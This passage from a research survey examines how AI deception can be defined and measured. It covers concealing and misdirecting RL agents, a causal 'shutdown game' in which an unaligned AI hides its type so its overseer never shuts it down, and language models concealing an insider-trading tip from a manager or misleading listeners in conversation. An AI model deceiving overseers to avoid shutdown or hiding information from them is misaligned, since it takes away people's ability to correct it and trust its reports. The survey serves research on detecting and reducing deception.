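where I is the mutual information between its goal and its actions, which measures how much the actions reveal. A negative β penalises revealing the goal. On a 5 × 5 grid with goals in the two top corners, Alice learned to go straight up for as long as possible before turning. A second agent, Bob, then trained to infer the goal from Alice's movements, and took about 30% longer to reach it than when Alice had trained to share information. In another game, Alice could collect a master key that opened both doors but lay on a longer route. It learned to take this detour in about half of the training runs, giving up some reward to keep its goal hidden.

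The penalty produces concealment by design. It does not distinguish true clues from consistently false ones, so it would penalize the misdirector as heavily as a runner that always steps towards the prize. The information index for the robots' lights has the same limitation. Alice is therefore a known negative for misdirection, and a test that classifies Alice as misdirecting has failed to separate misdirection from concealment.

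Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, model an observer that gives more probability to the goals for which the agent's moves so far look most efficient. Among the moves that still make progress, the agent chooses those that leave this observer most uncertain. The approach comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, whose agent first learned separately how to reach each goal honestly. Lewis and Miller found that an agent trained this way without a map of its environment learned little about the in-between areas where it had to be ambiguous. Their own agent is trained on deceptive routes from the start.

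The results include two warnings for anyone designing a test of deception. In continuous environments, the older method looked the most deceptive near the end of its route, but partly because it sometimes failed to reach the real goal, which can leave an observer unsure where the agent is going without deceiving it. In the grid environments, a pirate tried to intercept the agents. It caught the honest agent 64.5% of the time, the new deceptive agent 54.0% and the older one 79.5%. The deceptive agents sometimes convinced the pirate of a false goal that lay on its way to the real one, so deceiving it didn't help them.

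### Three kinds of false trail

Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, come closer to a set of labelled examples. They computed policies by mathematical optimisation, not by trial and error, and added one of three terms to the ordinary reward:

- Diversionary deception rewards behaviour that differs from the best honest policy, so that the observer reaches any wrong conclusion.
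- Targeted deception rewards behaviour close to a chosen false pattern, so that the observer reaches one particular wrong conclusion.
- Equivocal deception penalises any difference between how often the system visits its real goals and its decoy goals, so that both seem equally likely.

The policies were tested on a simulated computer network with five agents. In the simplest version, one agent was real and four were decoys, and an adversary used inverse reinforcement learning to identify the real one. Without deception, the adversary succeeded in at least 99 of 100 runs. With targeted deception, even at a low weight, it chose the intended decoy every time. At suitable weights, all three forms of deception earned at least 98% of the best possible reward.

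The diversionary results show why a policy should not be labelled deceptive from its training objective alone. At a weight of 0.4 the adversary never picked the real agent, but at 0.9 it did so 42 times in 100, about twice the rate of a random guess among five. Behaviour further from the honest policy is therefore not necessarily more misleading. The objective does not include the adversary, so only the adversary's guesses can show whether the deception worked.

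How much equivocal deception misleads also depends on the baseline. As the weight on equivocal deception varied, the adversary chose the real agent in 19 to 58 of every 100 runs and the chosen decoy in the rest. This hides a great deal compared with an honest policy, but narrowing the choice to two agents brings the adversary closer to the truth than its initial probability of 1/5 for each agent.

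| What training or optimisation rewards | What the policy is a known case of |
|---|---|
| A lower belief in the agent's true role | Misdirection, if the modelled listener resembles the real one |
| Behaviour close to a chosen false pattern | Misdirection, if the observer picks the decoy |
| Behaviour far from the honest policy | Neither, until the observer's answers are known |
| Equal visits to real and decoy goals | Concealment |
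| Actions that reveal little about the goal | Concealment |
| Uncertainty in a modelled observer | Concealment |

All these observers are fairly naive. Kim and colleagues assume an adversary that takes the behaviour it sees as serving the system's real goals, and they leave adversaries that expect deception for future work. An adversary that accounted for targeted deception could rule out the agent that looked most important.

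### Is an unpredictable agent misleading?

A more recent method rewards an agent simply for being hard to model. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, fit a small decision tree, the surrogate, to the agent's moves after each episode. The tree tries to predict the agent's action from its situation, and its accuracy A on moves held back from training goes into the final reward:

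[(1 − λ) × task reward + λ × (1 − 2A)] × time remaining.

The weight λ sets the balance between doing the task and defeating the tree. Deception is defined as 1 − A. Weights between 0.5 and 0.8 gave the best combination of success and unpredictability, both in a grid world where an opponent places obstacles and in a chase between a shark and a minnow. Higher weights made the agents erratic.

Shymanski and colleagues checked whether their agents were merely acting at random. They added noise to an ordinary minnow until its actions were as varied as those of the minnow trained with λ = 0.5, but the tree still predicted the noisy minnow more accurately than the trained one. Among agents trained with the same λ, randomness and deception scores were almost unrelated. The trained agents' unpredictability therefore has some structure.

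An agent's behavior can have structure without being misleading. In the grid world, the tree can ask at most three yes-or-no questions before predicting a move, so it has at most eight possible answers. It can therefore mispredict an agent that reacts to many details of its surroundings, even if an observer can easily see where the agent is going. An agent choosing uniformly at random among the four moves would score about 0.75 for deception without giving anyone a false belief.

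The runners show the opposite problem. The tree predicts the misdirector perfectly when given the prize's location and is right half the time without it. The same is true for an honest runner that always steps towards the prize. The score therefore cannot distinguish a runner that fools a trusting guard in every round from one that never does.

The clearest example of apparent deception in these experiments has a similar weakness. The minnow approached the shark, curved away and slipped past, which Shymanski and colleagues describe as baiting. But the shark was programmed to point at the minnow's current position at every step. It did not predict where the minnow would go, so the minnow could exploit this rule without changing any expectation.

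The grid world would allow a more direct test, because its opponent does not know where the agent's goal is. An experimenter could train a model to guess the goal instead of the agent's next move, and use the guesses only to measure deception, not to reward the agent for it. If the guesses were no better than chance, the agent would be concealing its goal, and if they were reliably worse than chance, it would be misleading the model. The model would have to be trained on other agents' behaviour, because a model trained on an agent that consistently misdirects would learn to correct for the misdirection.

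## Testing intention by changing what the listener knows

Skyrms's definition uses the sender's benefit instead of intention, but other researchers have tried to define intention in a way that experimenters can test. They compare the original game with a version that differs in one respect. In the altered game, for example, the listener might already know the hidden fact or be certain to do what the sender wants. If the sender would behave differently there, the difference helps explain its behaviour in the original game.

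### Games drawn as causal diagrams

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, draw each game as a diagram in which circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow shows what an agent observes before it decides. Each chance event and payoff has a rule for how it depends on whatever points to it. A decision has no such rule until the agent adopts a policy.

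A diagram of the runner and the guard would have a dotted arrow from the prize's location to the runner's first step, and another from that step to the guard's choice of door. Deleting the second arrow gives the guard that cannot see steps, which served as a control in earlier cases. Ward and colleagues instead add a dotted arrow from the prize's location to the guard's choice, which gives a guard that knows where the prize is.

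### The shutdown game

In their main example, the sender is an AI system and the listener is a human overseer. The AI is equally likely to be aligned or not aligned with the human's preferences, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help people. The human sees this choice and decides whether to shut the AI down. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the human's.

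| Type of AI | AI's action | Left running | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Helps | 11, 1 | −9, −1 |
| Aligned | Doesn't help | 9, 1 | −11, −1 |
| Unaligned | Helps | 9, −1 | −11, 1 |
| Unaligned | Doesn't help | 11, −1 | −9, 1 |

If the AI helped only when it was aligned, the human's best reply would be to shut down any AI that didn't help. An unaligned AI would then earn −9 by not helping and 9 by helping, so at equilibrium the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down.

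Ward and colleagues say that a sender has an incentive to deceive a listener about a hidden fact if the game passes three checks.

1. At equilibrium, the sender has an incentive to influence the listener's decision. This means that the sender has some worse policy available, and that the listener's decisions would change if it adapted to that policy. Here the worse policy is to help only when aligned, and the human would then shut the AI down half the time.
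2. This incentive disappears in the game where the listener observes the fact. A human who could see the AI's type would shut down every unaligned AI and no aligned one, whatever the AI did.
3. A listener that observed the fact would act differently from the real one, even if the sender kept its policy. The real human never shuts the AI down, and the informed one would do so half the time.

The human earns 0 on average at equilibrium and would earn 1 with full information. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if the sender affects the listener's payoff only through the listener's decision, no sender policy is better for the listener than a truthful one.

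The AI conceals whether it is aligned by pooling, that is, by acting the same way in both cases, so the human's belief that it is aligned stays at 0.5. The human is indifferent between the two options, and the equilibrium exists only because the human breaks the tie by leaving the AI running. Ward and colleagues wanted a definition that covered omissions as well as falsehoods, because such a definition sets a high standard for systems that have to be safe.

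The check with an informed listener also makes the definition narrower than it may seem. Suppose a boxer's half-punch both misleads the opponent about the next target and drives them back a step. The half-punch would still influence an opponent who knew the real target, so by this definition the boxer would have no incentive to deceive. Ward and colleagues accepted this because they saw no way to separate the two kinds of influence without modelling beliefs explicitly.

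### Incentives without a motive

Two further examples show how much the definition includes. In one, an AI and a human help to run a nuclear command system. An intelligence report reveals whether another country is about to attack, and the AI decides whether the human receives it, without knowing what it contains. The human wants to launch only if an attack is coming, while the AI never wants a launch. Without the report, the human launches only if an attack is more likely than not, so the AI delivers the report in that case and withholds it when an attack is less likely. With a 30% chance of attack, withholding the report gives the AI a reward of 1, compared with an average of 0.4 for delivering it. The AI then has an incentive to deceive the human about something the AI itself doesn't know.

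In the other example, based on a thought experiment by Paul Christiano, an AI reports whether a diamond is still in a vault. It earns 1 for an accurate prediction and nothing for a simple statement that the diamond is or isn't there. The accurate prediction is a set of coordinates too precise for the human to understand, so the human has to guess. The game passes all three checks, because a plain statement would have changed the human's answer. Yet the AI earns the same whether the human guesses right or wrong.

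The word "incentive" is therefore misleading. Under the definition, the sender's best policy must lead the listener to act differently than it would under some other sender policy, but the sender need not gain from the difference. Ward and colleagues describe the vault case as deception that arises as a side effect. Because the definition includes this case, it cannot distinguish an agent that learned to keep its listener ignorant from one that, like the coin collector, was only pursuing something else.

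### Adding intention

A year later, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, made intention part of the definition. They start from a philosophical account on which deceivers intentionally cause a false belief that they do not share. A sender deceives a listener about a claim if

- the sender intends to bring about the listener's decision,
- the listener believes the claim, and the claim is false, and
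- the sender does not believe the claim.

Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would if it knew the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had known the claim to be false. Philosophers call this acceptance, to distinguish it from ordinary belief. The second condition is needed because some agents act the same way whether or not the claim is true. A guard that always goes left, even when it can see the prize on the right, acts as if it knew the prize was on the left, but it has no belief about the prize.

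A sender intends an effect, by their definition, if it would have decided differently had that effect already been assured.

Their main example is a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the sender knows which. The sender defends or retreats, and the listener sees this before deciding whether to attack. The sender earns 2 for not being attacked and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The listener earns 1 for attacking a weak sender or not attacking a strong one.

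| Type of sender | Sender's action | Not attacked | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defends | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Strong | Retreats | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak | Defends | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weak | Retreats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one equilibrium, every sender defends and the listener attacks only senders that retreat, so no attacks occur. A weak sender earns 2 by defending and would earn 1 by retreating. When a sender defends, the listener earns 0.9 on average by holding back and would earn 0.1 by attacking.

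This counts as deception whenever the sender is weak. If the listener were certain not to attack, a weak sender would retreat and earn 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The listener believes that the sender is strong, because it never attacks and would have attacked if it had known the sender was weak. The sender does not believe that it is strong, because it defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not depend on whether it is strong.

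By this definition, a strong sender does not believe that it is strong either, even though it can see that it is, because it would have defended anyway. The definition cannot distinguish a sender that knows a fact but ignores it from one that does not know the fact. This does not matter in the war game, where a strong sender gives nobody a false belief, but it can matter when the sender makes mistakes.

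### The submarine and the umpire

Ward and colleagues give two examples of misleading that their definition excludes. In one, a submarine sends another the location of a minefield. The message is honest, but noise in the channel corrupts it, and the second submarine forms a false belief. The sender wanted to influence where the other submarine went, but did not intend to send it towards the mines. Under the 2023 definition, an agent that influences something intends only the best of the possible outcomes, and sailing towards the mines is not the best, so the condition about intention excludes this case.

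In the other case, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire meant the player to accept the call, and the player now believes something false. This time, the condition about the sender's own belief rules out deception, because the umpire believed the call.

The odd consequence from the war game reappears if someone bribes the umpire. Suppose an umpire who would normally call honestly now intends to call every ball in, so that the player accepts that it was in. One ball is out, but the umpire mistakenly sees it as in and makes the planned call. The umpire thinks the call is true, but would have made it either way. Under the behavioural definition, the umpire therefore has no belief about whether the ball was in, and the case counts as deception.

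A corrupt umpire can also tell the truth by accident. If the umpire sees the ball as in but dishonestly calls it out, and it really was out, the player's belief is true, so the call is not deception under the 2023 definition. It does count as deception under the functional definition in *AI Deception*, which compares the listener's belief with the sender's and allows the listener's belief to be true. The functional definition is better for judging whether a sender is honest, while the 2023 definition is better for measuring what happened to the listener.

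### A correct probability that counts as a false belief

In the war game, 90% of senders are strong and all senders defend. The listener knows the sender's policy exactly and is correctly 90% confident that the sender it faces is strong. But because the listener always holds back, the definition treats it as certain that the sender is strong, and that belief is false the 10% of the time when the sender is weak.

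Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is the relevant notion when agents try to influence each other's behaviour. A weak sender's payoff depends on whether the listener attacks, not on whether the listener is 90% or 100% confident. They acknowledge that treating belief as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than treating it as continuous.

The greater difficulty is that acceptance depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. Suppose that attacking a weak sender earned the listener 10 instead of 1. After seeing a sender defend under the same policy, the listener would expect 1 from attacking and 0.9 from holding back, so it would attack. By the definition, it would then believe that the sender was weak, although the probability of this was still only 0.1. Smith and colleagues suggest attributing a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour.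 By that standard, it is better to describe the listener as assigning a probability of 0.9 to the sender not being weak, because this predicts that it will attack once the reward for attacking a weak sender exceeds 9. A listener that was certain the sender was not weak would hold back whatever the reward, so an experimenter can tell the two apart by varying the stakes.

A listener that randomises raises a similar problem. In the poker game with a one-chip bet, the caller's probability that the bettor holds the jack is 1/4 after every bet, yet it folds a third of the time and calls the rest. If we treat its random choice as part of the situation, the caller counts as believing that the bettor holds the king when it folds and the jack when it calls, even though its evidence is the same.

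The weak sender's defence did not produce the listener's confidence either, because a listener that could not see the sender would also give "strong" a probability of 0.9 and hold back. The defence matters only because retreating, the honest action, would have revealed that the sender was weak. The war game is therefore another case of concealment, and a criterion based on the listener's probabilities need not count it as deception.

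### Compared with which policy?

The intention test builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Under that paper's definition, an agent intends to affect something if an alternative action would be at least as good as the chosen one once that thing was fixed at the value the chosen action would give it. When an agent has several reasons for acting, the definition uses the smallest set of effects that, if fixed in this way, would make the alternative at least as good, so unwanted side effects don't count as intended.

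Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on which alternative its choice is compared with. In one of their examples, a man chooses between two jobs that pay the same, one that would impress his girlfriend and one that would please his parents. The salary is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend is worth 3, pleasing his parents is worth 2, and working subtracts 1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total of 7. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because not working would be at least as good only if he got both anyway. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way.

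In the war game, too, the result depends on which alternative policy the test considers. Suppose the listener is certain not to attack. Always defending earns the sender 2.9 on average, while the honest policy, where only strong senders defend, would earn 3, so by this test the sender intended to prevent the attack. But if the only alternative considered is always retreating, which would earn just 2.1, the test finds no such intention. An honest policy is a natural comparison in a game this simple, but it is much less clear what an honest agent would do in physical deception or Stratego.

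Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require the intended outcome to be the best one that the agent considers possible, and the 2023 definition of deception keeps this rule. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) show a problem with the rule, using the example of a program that recommends addictive videos to keep people watching. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app running, which is even better for the program but has nothing to do with its recommendations. The rule implies that the program intends people to watch only when they fall asleep. The same problem could arise in the war game. If the listener occasionally went home for reasons of its own, and the sender liked this outcome best, then the weak sender would no longer count as intending merely to prevent an attack, and its deception would go undetected.

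Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. Their revised definition treats an outcome as guaranteed only in the situations where the agent brought it about. It also implies that agents never intend outcomes they do not believe they can affect.

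Which outcomes an agent counts as intending also depends on how the diagram divides events into variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which an agent saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley into one person, whose body stops it. The agent intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but intends the death if one variable covers both. The diagram of the war game has a variable for the listener's decision but no separate one for its belief, so the intention in the 2023 definition is about what the listener does, whereas misdirection depends on what the listener believes.

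### Why watching the agent is not enough

Ward and colleagues warned in 2023 that an agent's behaviour may not reveal its beliefs and intentions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how serious this problem is for an agent that chooses the action that its internal model of the world predicts will be best.

In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments and has learned their exact success rates, 40% for treatment A and 60% for treatment B, so it prefers B. The patients then also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit all the earlier data perfectly. In one, the success rates with the drug are 20% for A and 80% for B. In the other, they are 80% for A and 40% for B. An AI with either model would choose B before the drug was introduced. Afterwards,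 an AI with the first model would still choose B, but one with the second would switch to A.

An agent's past behaviour can sometimes provably rule out a choice in an altered environment, especially if the new condition was already common in the old one. If the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Observing the agent in several altered environments narrows the possibilities. The intention test depends on what a sender would do in an altered game, so an experimenter usually has to create that game.

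Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, offer a measure that works directly from a known policy. They ask how close the policy comes to the one that would make an event most likely:

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min),

where P is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could give it. The denominator is the agent's scope of agency. If it is small, the agent could do little about the event and the quotient means little. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. If one case is inconclusive, they generate similar ones, such as a slower car or a pedestrian who was visible earlier, and average the results with more weight on the cases where the agent had more influence.

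For the runners, the event would be a guard that follows steps ending up at the wrong door. The runner can make this certain or impossible, so its scope of agency is 1. The misdirector's quotient is 1 wherever the prize is. The coin collector's is 1 when the prize is on the right and 0 when it is on the left, or 0.5 on average, so checking similar cases avoids wrongly accusing it of deception. But the fifth runner, whose coin always lay on the side away from the prize, also has a quotient of 1 in every case. The quotient measures how well a policy brings about an outcome, even one that played no part in its training. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which extends the quotient from reaching particular states to more complex conditions, notes that a high value in a single state may have other explanations.

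### Checking agents that have been trained

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, turned the definition into an automatic check and applied it to agents during training. For every possible situation in a game, their program works out whether the sender intends to cause the listener's decision, compared with a reference policy, and whether each agent believes the claim. It labels the policy deceptive if all the conditions hold in at least one situation.

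The experiments used two games, the war game and a guessing game. In the guessing game, the sender sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and sends a number to the listener, who bets on what the sender saw. The sender normally benefits if the listener bets correctly. In one in ten rounds, it benefits more if the listener bets on the next number up (or on 0 if the true number is 2). The listener had a fixed policy in both games, and in the guessing game it always trusted the sender.

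In both games, the unrestricted sender learned a policy that the check labelled deceptive. Sahbane and colleagues then tried two remedies. Shielding starts with a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better one only if the new policy passes the check. It found the best honest policy in both games. The second remedy, path-specific objectives, removes the arrow from the sender's decision to the listener's during training, so the sender learns as if it could not influence the listener. This produced the best honest policy in the war game, but in the guessing game the sender learned nothing useful, because influencing the listener was its only source of reward.

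The check gives both deceptive policies the same label, but they affect the listener's beliefs differently. In the war game, a weak sender leaves the listener's probability of the truth at 0.1, where it started. In the guessing game, a listener that knows the sender's policy trusts a message 90% of the time, so a false message misdirects it, lowering its probability of the true number from 1/3 to 0.1.

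Sahbane and colleagues used training without the arrow as a remedy, but it is also the blind-listener control that several earlier experiments lacked. Weak senders defended when the listener could respond to them and retreated when it couldn't, so they had learned to defend because of the listener's response. In the guessing game, the same control produces an arbitrary policy. This still shows that the false messages depended on the listener, but it provides no honest policy for comparison.

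Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are a proof of concept. Each game lasts one step, its best policies are easy to find without training, and checking every situation would be impractical in a large game. The check can also be used only when the diagram and the payoffs are known. It then establishes whether a policy meets the definition, but it is not a way to discover an unknown network's intentions.

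### Retraining or asking

Under the definitions, an agent has a policy for every altered version of a game, but a trained network usually has only one policy. The experimenter can retrain the network in the altered game or test the existing network there without retraining, and the two methods can produce different results.

If a network has learned to defend in the war game and its only input is its own type, it cannot detect that the listener will now hold back whatever happens. It will go on defending when weak, and an experimenter who tested only the existing network would conclude that it never intended to prevent an attack. If the experimenter retrained it with such a listener, it would learn to retreat when weak. Retraining shows what the reward favoured, while testing the existing network applies a more demanding standard, which is whether its policy responds to the listener's situation.

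Even retraining can fail to show whether the sender intended to deceive if it has nothing to gain by changing. Ward and colleagues proved in 2024 that their behavioural test agrees with the definition based on an agent's own beliefs and goals, but only for an agent that performs optimally after every change and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by it. A runner that knows the guard will stand at the wrong door wins the prize whichever way it steps first, so it might keep its detour out of habit. A small penalty for the detour would resolve this, because the runner would then gain by dropping a detour it no longer needed.

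Testing the existing network works best if the network can detect the change. Ward and colleagues applied the test to the agents from the platform-game experiments. By this test, the agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level had not intended to get the coin, but the agent trained with coins in different places had intended to.

With a language model, the experimenter can write the change into the prompt, but the new words may also affect the model in other ways. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it did so. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the prompt named the explosive, or that naming it led GPT-4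 to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, similarly changed what the listener knew. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system that had bought shares after a secret tip about a merger. A manager then asked whether the system had received non-public information. One version of the prompt made clear that the manager knew only what the system had reported about the trade, and the other made clear that the manager had already seen the tip. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before it produced one, so that a random choice of words would not be mistaken for a preference.

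With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager didn't know. This is direct evidence that a sender's choice can depend on whether the listener can be misled. But the effect depended heavily on how the questions were worded. For Gemma it was 59 points with positive framing and only 8 with negative framing, and for Qwen it was 25 and 1.

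Another of Shkolnikov's comparisons shows how easily an experimenter could misjudge the purpose behind such a result. Under the positive framing, instructing Gemma to maximise returns raised its preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the trading gains. A system pursuing returns should have become more honest when concealment meant losing the gains, but the same instruction raised the preference for concealment by 3 points. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably register which answer would lose the money.

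## Measuring deception by the listener's loss

A speaker's intentions are hard to establish, and an experimenter may care more about what happened to the listener. In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Carroll and colleagues (2024) disregard intention and count a speaker as deceptive if the listener would have done better without the conversation. The size of the listener's loss can then serve as a measure of deception or as a penalty in training.

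### A house with too few bedrooms

In their model, the speaker sees the state of the world and sends a message. The listener has a prior belief about the state and a model of how the speaker chooses messages. The listener combines the two by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its model of the speaker can be wrong, just as the guard's model of the runner can.

The counterfactual listener ignores the messages and acts on its prior belief throughout. Regret is the difference between the two:

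regret = (reward when acting on the prior) − (reward when acting after the messages),

where both rewards are expected totals over the whole interaction. Positive regret makes the speaker deceptive, negative regret makes it altruistic, and zero makes it neutral. (The printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts the definition that Abdulhai and colleagues give in words.) The comparison is the no-signal baseline from signalling games, applied to a whole conversation.

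In their example, Sam is selling a house and Luca has to decide whether to sign up for a showing. Suppose Luca needs three bedrooms. Visiting a house that has them is worth 3, a wasted trip is worth −1, and staying at home is worth 0, so Luca should go if the probability of three bedrooms is above 1/4. This house has two. Luca's prior for three is 0.2, so without Sam's help Luca would stay at home. Sam says that there are three. Luca assumes that Sam's statements are true 90% of the time, and now gives three bedrooms a probability of

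(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

Luca goes and wastes the trip, so the regret is 0 − (−1) = 1.

Luca's prior and Sam's message vary between rows of the table, but the house always has two bedrooms. The last column gives the drop in Luca's probability that it has two bedrooms.

| Prior for three bedrooms | Sam's message | Belief afterwards | Does Luca go? | Regret | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
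| 0.2 | "Three bedrooms" | 0.69 | Yes | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | "Three bedrooms" | 0.86 | Yes, as without Sam | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | Nothing | 0.40 | Yes, as without Sam | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | "Two bedrooms" | 0.07 | No | −1 | −0.33 |
| 0.2 | "Two bathrooms" | 0.50 | Yes | 1 | 0.30 |

In the third row, Sam could have saved Luca a trip by mentioning the bedrooms, but the omission is neutral because Luca would have gone anyway. Luca lost 1 compared with a buyer who knew the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that some omissions are inevitable, since nobody can describe everything about a house. Under their baseline, avoidable omissions also count as neutral unless the silence itself changes what the listener believes.

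In the last row, Sam truthfully says that there are two bathrooms, and the photographs confirm it. Suppose 80% of houses with three bedrooms have two bathrooms, compared with 20% of smaller houses. Luca's probability for three bedrooms then rises to 0.5, and Luca makes a wasted trip. The true statement causes the same regret as the lie in the first row.

Whether a white lie counts as deception depends on what the listener's reward measures. Suppose a nutritionist exaggerates how much energy exercise brings, and the patient takes up exercise and benefits. Under the formula, the nutritionist is altruistic if the reward measures the patient's health, but deceptive if it measures the accuracy of the patient's beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the formula can handle such cases if the experimenter chooses the reward carefully, but in choosing it the experimenter also decides the disputed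 question of whether a helpful lie is deceptive.

### When beliefs and decisions disagree

The lie in the second row made Luca's belief much less accurate but had no effect on the decision. *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) describes precisely when the two kinds of loss occur together. If there are only two possible states, moving a listener's belief away from the truth can make its decision worse or leave it as good as before, but can never improve it. When a lie concerns a single yes-or-no fact, the two kinds of loss can therefore disagree only in the way they do in the second row.

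When a listener must accept or reject an option, such as visiting a house, the choice depends on the total probability the listener gives to the acceptable states. Sobel proves that moving this probability in the wrong direction never helps such listeners and harms at least some of them. Luca escaped harm in the second row only because Luca was already willing to go. A buyer to whom a good showing was worth 1 instead of 3 would go only if the probability was above 1/2. The same lie would raise that buyer's probability from 0.4 to 0.86 and lead to a wasted trip. An experimenter could therefore catch the lie by calculating regret for a range of buyers.

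With more facts, one loss can rise while the other falls. When Sam mentioned the bathrooms, Luca's probability for the truth about the bedrooms fell by 0.30, but the probability for two bathrooms rose from 0.32 to 1. Luca's beliefs became more accurate overall, but the decision got worse. A listener's beliefs can also become less accurate overall while the decision improves. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a seller who lies that a small house is big. The house has many bedrooms, which the buyer wants, and the lie leads the buyer to expect them. In 2024, Abdulhai and colleagues left open whether a speaker deceives by making a listener's beliefs slightly worse overall but better on the points that matter.

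### Fifty people's ratings

To find out which loss better matches ordinary judgments, Abdulhai and colleagues showed 50 people ten exchanges from each of three scenarios: the house sale, a consultation with a nutritionist, and small talk between two colleagues. The formal model generated the speaker's moves, and a language model turned them into natural sentences. The participants rated how deceptive each exchange was from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlations with their ratings.

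| Scenario | Loss in task reward | Loss in belief | Combined | GPT-4's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief loss matched people's ratings better than task loss did in all three scenarios. The combined measure did best, but Abdulhai and colleagues obtained its weights by regression. If they fitted them to the same ratings, the combined measure could not have done worse than either part. A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings, and one of 0.37 for about 14%, so the measure does not capture most of what people regarded as deceptive in the nutritionist scenario. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that people's judgments were noisier there because it was unclear how the listener would interpret the messages.

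### Belief misalignment in conversations

The 2025 work applies the approach to conversations between language models and replaces regret with a measure called belief misalignment:

misalignment = (final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / (number of the speaker's messages).

The distance is the sum of the listener's errors over a list of yes-or-no facts. For the house, the facts are whether it is big, is in a quiet neighbourhood, and has a garage, a basement and a backyard. A positive score means the conversation left the listener further from the truth.

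The formal listener is naive, meaning that it takes each stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, whatever the speaker stands to gain. Luca was a naive listener with ε = 0.1. In the actual conversations, the listener was a language model whose instructions gave it no reason to suspect deception, and a second language model estimated the listener's beliefs after each message.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 27B, a Mistral model, and two sizes of Llama 3.1, each with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). The speakers bargained over a set of items or tried to persuade a buyer to visit a house, a patient to adopt healthier habits, or a donor to give to charity. According to the paper, the models deceived in about 26% of their messages without being told to, and models trained with human feedback did so at an average rate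 of 43%. Telling models to deceive increased their deceptiveness by up to 31%.

The first two figures appear to measure different things. The 26% matches the average share of messages that a judging model classified as deceptive across the four tasks. The 43% matches the average belief misalignment, 0.426 after rescaling to run from 0 to 1, which is an amount rather than a frequency. In the house task, the original scores ran from roughly −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a conversation that left the buyer's accuracy unchanged would score 0.67. The average score in that task was 0.42, which would mean that conversations brought the buyer closer to the truth on average.

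Comparisons between models are safer, because rescaling the scores does not change how the models rank. In the house task, instruction tuning raised the larger Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.67 and the smaller one's from 0.37 to 0.49, but in the nutrition task it lowered both. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that tuning can make models more deceptive when deception helps them reach a goal.

### Checking the misalignment scores

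Models told to lie should score higher than the same models told to be honest. But in the house task, five of the eight models scored higher when told to be honest, and one scored the same. The larger instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overridden the instruction to lie, and that the instruction to be honest may have backfired, just as trying not to think of something can bring it to mind. Another possible explanation is that the scores are a poor measure of lying.

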